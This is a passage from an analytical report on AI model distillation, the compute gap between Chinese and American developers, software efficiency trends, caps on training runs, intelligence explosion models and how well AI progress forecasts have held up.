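By this standard, inventing better methods is unlikely to be enough. Companies with little compute have a strong incentive to use it efficiently, and DeepSeek has invented important methods such as latent attention. But the leaders have more chips for experiments and pay researchers more. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs, which favours companies that can afford such runs.

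Copying the leaders' methods works better. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. But a follower that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leaders keep working. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their models.

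Distillation favors followers because the leaders have no stronger outside model to learn from. But Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, it reduces the compute a follower needs by several-fold, not tenfold. If distillation reduced it by a factor of four, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute would still be at a 2.5-fold disadvantage.

The evidence for this guess is thin, as Epoch AI admits. Much of it comes from student models that DeepSeek, and presumably OpenAI, distilled from their own models, so a company that sees only a competitor's answers might save less compute. Some of the comparisons also concern the number of parameters or training tokens, and it isn't clear how these translate into compute.

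The Hindustan Times reports that researchers put Chinese AI three to six months behind the best American models. It also reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a research organisation in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The article doesn't give his reasoning.

Converting the delay into compute allows a rough comparison of the two estimates. The training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If software progress is about threefold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about twofold in three months and fourfold in six. An extra delay of three to six months would therefore correspond to a saving in compute of roughly two- to fourfold. If software progress is tenfold a year, the upper end of the estimates for all of training, the saving would be closer to three- to sevenfold. Both ranges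 fit Epoch AI's estimate of "several-fold". However, Epoch AI's and Khan's estimates are both informed guesses, and Khan may have relied on some of the same evidence.

### What a follower has to do for itself

Lambert thinks distillation is useful to Chinese developers but not crucial, mainly because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the compute for this training is used to generate the model's own attempts at problems, and another model's attempts can't replace them. A developer trying to catch up therefore needs its own chips, practice problems and software for this stage, no matter how much text it has collected.

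Distilled text mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning by giving it some early successes to build on. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason from a base model without this preparation, so other developers can skip it too, though training would be somewhat less efficient. A company cut off from American models could also pay human experts to write worked solutions, as American companies do. This would be slower and more expensive than distillation, but China has plenty of suitable experts.

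Developers also need to know how to use the good answers they collect. A teacher's text can make a student worse, so Lambert calls working out how to use such data a research problem. This would mean that the developers who gain most from distillation are already skilled at training models.

Lambert may underestimate the effect for two reasons. First, a leading model can contribute to reinforcement learning by grading the student's attempts, which LawAI counts as distillation in today's broad sense. Second, Lambert was writing in February 2026, when Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which he considered negligible. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, 80 times as many. These numbers affect his view of how much some developers were distilling, but not his argument that developers must run reinforcement learning themselves.

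Zhu, whose company does not distil other developers' models, says that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training quickly makes a model much more capable, and that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within months. But he thinks that once the distilled data has raised the scores, a team can no longer tell whether its own pretraining was any good, so it doesn't learn how to build the next model. ByteDance has an interest in attributing its competitors' success to distillation, but the point about lost feedback is sensible. A developer could avoid this problem by testing its base models before adding any distilled data.

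### How much the teacher's full reasoning adds

Companies tend to show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI described a test of how much more a student model learns from the full reasoning. It trained one copy of a pretrained model on the teacher model's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, which users can normally see. It trained a second copy on the teacher's exact reasoning.

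The training tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After this first round of training, the student that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better. OpenAI then gave both students further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning. After that, the student that had seen the exact reasoning did better only when both answered with the largest amount of compute tested, and the other student did better when they had less.

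These reports don't give the size of the difference, but the pattern supports part of Lambert's argument, that a student's own reinforcement learning can make up for much of what it missed in the teacher's text. The remaining advantage may exist because the exact reasoning taught the student to think longer, which helps only if the student has enough compute to do so.

Other experiments also find that full reasoning helps but that a student can learn a good deal without it. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student completed 41.5 percent of a set of website tasks after training on a teacher's actions and reasoning, and 33.6 percent after training on the actions alone. In *CoT-Proxy* (2026), Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano used only the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen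 model. Its score rose from 3 to 28 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and from 7 to 48 percent on AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in a set of apps.

The Qwen model started from almost nothing, so it had a lot to gain. A developer whose model is already near the frontier would gain less, and 28 percent is far below what leading models score. Still, hiding the full reasoning doesn't stop a competitor's model from learning useful skills.

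### The four-month lag of open models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the best ones are Chinese, so how far they lag behind the leading closed models is a rough measure of how well followers keep up. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

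The measured lag of four months is short for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, such a developer should be about ten months behind with equally good methods. If distillation cut the compute it needed by a factor of four, the lag would fall to about four months, which matches the measurement.

This isn't confirmation, because the lag would also be four months without any distillation if the followers had only 2.5 times less compute for training, or if their methods were four times as efficient. How much compute they have is uncertain because they can get some of it abroad. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists chip smuggling and remote use of foreign hardware among the ways Chinese developers make up for export controls. Epoch AI itself attributes the fairly steady gap in capability to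 a gap in compute that hasn't changed much either.

Individual models show the same ambiguity. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on the index with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scores 150.0 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Kimi K2.5 therefore came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. Half a year of ordinary software progress would account for a factor of 1.6 to 3, depending on the yearly rate assumed, leaving a factor of four to seven unexplained.

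Distillation could explain Kimi K2.5's efficiency, but xAI had also distilled from OpenAI's models, and its Grok 4 scores slightly lower, at 147.4, with an estimated 86 times as much compute. A difference in efficiency this large must have other causes as well.

The benchmarks may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Lambert thinks Chinese developers pay more attention to benchmark scores because they need the recognition. Distillation could add to this if a developer mostly collects answers to the kinds of question that appear in tests. The index also covers only models that someone has tested, and the leaders may be using stronger ones they haven't released.

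The best evidence would come from comparing similar developers that do and don't distil. ByteDance is the closest case. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation, and according to the Hindustan Times he acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. Zhu said in December that a clear gap to the leading American companies remained. This suggests that giving up distillation slows a developer down, but ByteDance differs from its competitors in many other ways, and neither executive said how many months it had lost.

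A larger test may already be under way. The Hindustan Times reports that new measures by Anthropic have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic doesn't promise that the effect will last. If distillation is the main reason the gap is small, Chinese models released over the next year should fall further behind. But the result will be hard to interpret, because Washington announced in November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, which should also widen the gap. Followers can also switch to other teachers, including one another's open models.

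### Followers that beat their teachers

In a memorandum of April 2026, the White House said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The next day, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gave a counterexample. Critics allege that Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus were distilled from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Both beat Opus 4.6 on a test of finding and exploiting security flaws in ten systems.

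The flaws were not public, so the developers could hardly have trained their models on the answers, which makes the test more convincing than a high score on a well-known benchmark. Qwen 3.5, the previous generation, did badly here despite scoring well on public benchmarks, so the test can reveal weaknesses that those benchmarks do not. However, the test covered a small sample of ten systems and a single field. On Epoch AI's broader index, Opus 4.6 scores 155.3, GLM 5.1 scores 149.9 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scores 149.1. GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus seem to have passed Opus 4.6, their alleged teacher, in one skill while remaining behind it overall.

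It's also uncertain how much the two Chinese models learned from Opus 4.6. Anthropic released it in early February, and both models came out about two months later, so any distillation from it must have happened late in their development. Anthropic's published counts for Alibaba and Zhipu begin in May and June, after the models were released, so they don't cover the period when this distillation could have happened. If the models learned from Opus 4.6, they may have gained the rest of their skill from other teachers or from their own reinforcement learning.

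A student model has also overtaken its teacher within one company. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time its best model, ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus. He therefore rejects the claim that Chinese models can never pass American frontier models because they learn from them. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to do so, but that they could, just as Sonnet passed Opus.

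Zhang disagrees, arguing that distillation can at best keep narrowing the gap and will hardly ever let a company pull ahead. The two views are partly compatible, because surpassing a particular teacher model is easier than surpassing the leading models. The student learns from a fixed version of the teacher while the teacher's developer trains the next model. By the time Lebovic published his results, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, and both did better than GLM 5.1 on the same test.

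## What each route implies for the pace of progress

Distillation spreads abilities that some model already has, so the pace of AI progress depends mostly on how fast the leading models improve. Forecasters usually estimate that pace by multiplying growth in compute by software progress. This method works while both keep growing at their past rates, but the estimate can be far off if compute stops growing or someone invents a much better architecture.

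### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, which is how many times more compute the methods of a chosen starting year would need to match the same performance. Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, and each year after that its training compute grows fivefold and its software efficiency triples.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Software efficiency | Effective compute (FLOP) |
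|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 9 | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 27 | 3.4 × 10²⁹ |

With compute growing fivefold a year and software improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. In 2029 the developer can train a model that would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2026 methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies 59 percent of this growth. If software improved tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year and compute's share would fall to 41 percent.

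As Epoch AI points out, the multiplication assumes that a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. But an old invention such as the transformer saves more compute as training runs get larger. If this effect accounts for a 1.6-fold yearly gain, and new methods and data contribute a further 1.9-fold gain, the combined gain is still about threefold, so the forecast holds as long as compute grows on trend.

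If compute stops growing, the 1.6-fold gain in software efficiency stops too. A forecaster who removed only the factor of 5 for compute growth would expect software to become 243 times as efficient in five years, instead of about 25 times. In this example, growing compute accounts for 77 percent of the growth in effective compute.

### If compute keeps growing

Training compute for the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Only part of that growth comes from better chips, and the rest comes from higher spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that spending on compute grows 3.7-fold a year. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and chips keep getting 30 percent cheaper each year, the 2030 successor to a $500 million training run would cost about $75 billion.

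The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at about 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent for Zhipu and 23 percent for MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. If these shares held, a developer with a $75 billion final run would spend roughly $330 to $780 billion on research and development compute in total. Unless revenue keeps growing very fast, a lack of money could slow the trend before 2030.

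Getting enough power to individual sites is a bigger problem than total supply. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double the current amount and equal to an average of 114 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts, or 4 to 14 percent of that average. But developers need that power at one site or a few linked ones, and the agency lists slow grid connections among the limits on growth, along with shortages of memory and chip packaging.

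Memory is already in short supply. The market researcher IDC estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. Only a few suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*).

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* judged training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. Fivefold annual growth from 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would reach 3 × 10²⁹ in 2030, so on that estimate the trend could continue until nearly the end of the decade. In 2029 it would pass 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the analysis's lowest estimate of what the available text could support.

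Data limits may slow progress before developers run out of text to train on. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that limits on the amount and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. Few records exist of skills such as choosing good research questions, so developers would have to film experts at work or build practice tasks for each skill.

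While compute grows, distillation passes each advance on to cheaper models and to competitors. But competitors can't distill a model that stays inside the company, so the longer a developer keeps its best model internal, the further competitors and public models can fall behind. Anthropic finished training three such internal models between July and October 2026, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

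### If compute stops growing

A government might cap training runs, or money or power might run short. Forethought used an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate how much more slowly efficiency would have improved under such limits.

| Training compute | Total gain in efficiency | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as it did | 21,400 | 7 months | 3.3 |
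| Stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155 | 13 months | 1.9 |

These yearly rates are probably too high, because Forethought spreads the gains over only 2017 to 2025. Epoch AI's rate of 2.23-fold a year, from nearly the same total, implies a period of about twelve years. Over twelve years, the doubling times would be about 10 and 20 months, and software would improve roughly 1.5-fold a year with fixed compute. The comparison between the two rows holds for either period, because fixing compute halves the number of doublings in both.

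Almost all of the gain at fixed compute also comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Without another invention of that size, the pace could be far slower. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale add only 9 percent a year.

Better data could keep progress above that. The experiment with model recipes and datasets from different years found a 1.57-fold yearly gain even though it used only small runs. It is more direct evidence about a compute freeze than an extrapolation from LSTMs, although the people who built those datasets had more compute each year to filter and test them.

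If model scale were frozen, distillation could keep lowering prices for a while, but a better teacher model would have to come from better methods, data or reinforcement learning at the same scale.

### Caps on training runs

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a possible cap on training compute. Governments would ban training runs above a set limit, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check one another's compliance. However, better software lets developers do more below the cap.

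Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today and governments cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in one proposal that Forethought discusses. Software would then have to become 1,000 times as efficient before a permitted run could produce such a model.

| Software progress per year | Years until the cap fails |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 17 |
| 1.9-fold | 11 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 3 |
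| 60-fold | 1.7 |

Barnett cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold and concludes that governments would have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Forethought argues that there is less need to restrict research if most gains depend on scale, since a cap on compute would then also slow software progress.

The rate that applies depends partly on whether a stronger model already exists. The 60-fold figure measures how fast developers catch up with a known capability, and distillation helps them do it. A developer under the cap could train on answers from a model made before the cap took effect. A cap would therefore delay new capabilities longer than it would delay the spread of old ones. If the earlier model's parameters are public, governments can't easily withdraw it, because the best open models take up only about a terabyte and run on a few chips.

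The cap also has to cover the experiments in which researchers look for better software. Final training runs take up only 10 to 23 percent of research spending at the three companies Denain and Wu examined, so a limit on the largest run would leave most experiments untouched.

Some proposals would let compute grow while slowing research. AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, would raise the largest training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought doubts that this could slow software progress, because larger runs make it easier to notice inventions whose benefits depend on scale. If chips get 30 percent cheaper each year, scaling up a run that costs $500 million today by the same factor would bring its cost to about $20 trillion by 2035.

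### Whether software could accelerate by itself

If AI systems do the research, better software can speed up further software progress, because it makes the AI researchers more capable or lets more of them run on the same chips. A software intelligence explosion occurs when this acceleration sustains itself without extra chips or human researchers.

In the usual model, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of total research more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is below 1, the workforce grows too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress slows down.

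*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published central estimates of r that range from about 0.8 to 4. The estimates for language models come from years when training compute was growing quickly. If fixed compute halves software progress, as in the freeze calculation, it also halves r. One estimate would then drop from 1.89 to 0.95, just below the threshold.

The estimate of r may also need to be revised upwards, because earlier estimates assumed threefold software progress a year and Ho now thinks tenfold is more likely. With research effort unchanged, that would raise r by a factor of about 2.1 (ln 10/ln 3), enough to cancel the halving. Ho still leans against an explosion because, if large gains at fixed compute were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them already. He puts the chance of software becoming 100,000 times as efficient in a single year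 at about 15 percent.

Scale dependence can support the case for an explosion. If each new level of compute makes different inventions useful, we can infer little from past inventions about how many remain. AI researchers working with runs of 10³² FLOP might find many methods that nobody could have noticed at 10²⁷. Gains from data may also depend less on scale, in which case AI systems could make progress by building better practice tasks for their successors.

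But data would become harder to improve at some point. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts and software that humans wrote, and neither can supply examples of work better than any human's. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Even if every step takes 50 percent longer than it otherwise would, each can still take less time than the one before. This argument works only if the percentage stays about the same from step to step, which Forethought finds plausible but can't test.

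*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An intelligence explosion needs the return on research to exceed 1 for both.

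The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, so the return, calculated from the logarithms, is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The paper estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, based on the rising length of tasks that AI can complete. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. The paper doesn't treat 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and some come from different periods.

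The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, an omission that matters for distillation. If Byrnes is right that small models become more efficient mainly by learning from ever larger teachers, part of the measured efficiency progress would disappear once training compute stopped growing. A fall of about 6 percent would bring the efficiency return down to 1.

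AI has already begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

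The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the 1.9-fold speed-up in results. They may be overestimating, or their work may speed up while experiments still wait for chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout, so the study doesn't show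 whether software progress could keep accelerating without that growth.

### If a better architecture appears

The effect of a new architecture is easier to judge in months of ordinary progress. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency over K2 equals four months of progress, though only part of that gain came from its architecture. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, about 77-fold by extrapolation, would equal 19 months. If a new design's advantage also grew with compute, as the transformer's did, progress would be faster from then on.

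A gain from a new architecture would probably arrive gradually. Developers have mixed new layers with old ones, and MiniMax went back to full attention for a time. Finding the right settings can also take years. Researchers did not work out how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text until 2022, five years after the transformer's invention.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expects a sudden jump from a different kind of AI that will succeed language models. He thinks it will learn without large collections of human data and need very little compute to reach human-level ability. Researchers could then run experiments quickly and would soon get close to the best the method could do. He finds some support in the history of language models, because he thinks their learning algorithms have improved little beyond the transformer and scaling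 it correctly. If little remains to be found once the basic idea is right, a long search for improvements would not slow progress.

Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence, and nobody has demonstrated a system like the one he expects. But he does give a reason why the transformer might be a poor guide. The mistake in dividing compute lasted so long partly because finding it took many expensive runs. A method that needs little compute would avoid that delay. It would also make a cap on training runs ineffective, since anyone with a few chips could train a dangerous model.

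A shift to a new method could also initially slow down AI systems that do research. Today's models understand transformers because they were trained on millions of human-written explanations and programs. Forethought points out that a newly invented method has no such literature, so AI systems might fall behind humans at working with methods the systems invent, even if they match humans at existing ones. They could write their own practice material, but this would take time and compute.

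Distillation would make an ordinary change of architecture spread faster. Developers could immediately train a new design on text written by the best transformers, and those who stuck with transformers could train them on the new design's outputs if its owner let them query it. If Byrnes is right that the next kind of AI won't rely on training data, text from existing models would be much less useful for building it.

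### How forecasts have fared

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. In January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. In November 2026, it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

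*METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold growth and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons. If that share still holds, time horizons would double about every eight months with fixed compute, or more slowly if the software gains depend on scale.

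METR's individual measurements of how long a task a model can complete are very noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's trend may also exaggerate progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than in METR's tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest.

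Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several measures of progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

Most forecasters have nevertheless expected too little progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but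 models reached 94 percent by September.

Specialists also underestimated how much AI would speed up research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. This record is a reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent slowdown. It is weaker evidence about a freeze, because compute and software were both growing throughout.

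Forecasters have had little chance to see what happens when a developer slows down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 to address safety and security concerns. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that this delay of about six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true postponement is slightly longer.

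The predicted effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Under the same model, making developers wait 14 days before using each new AI system for AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.
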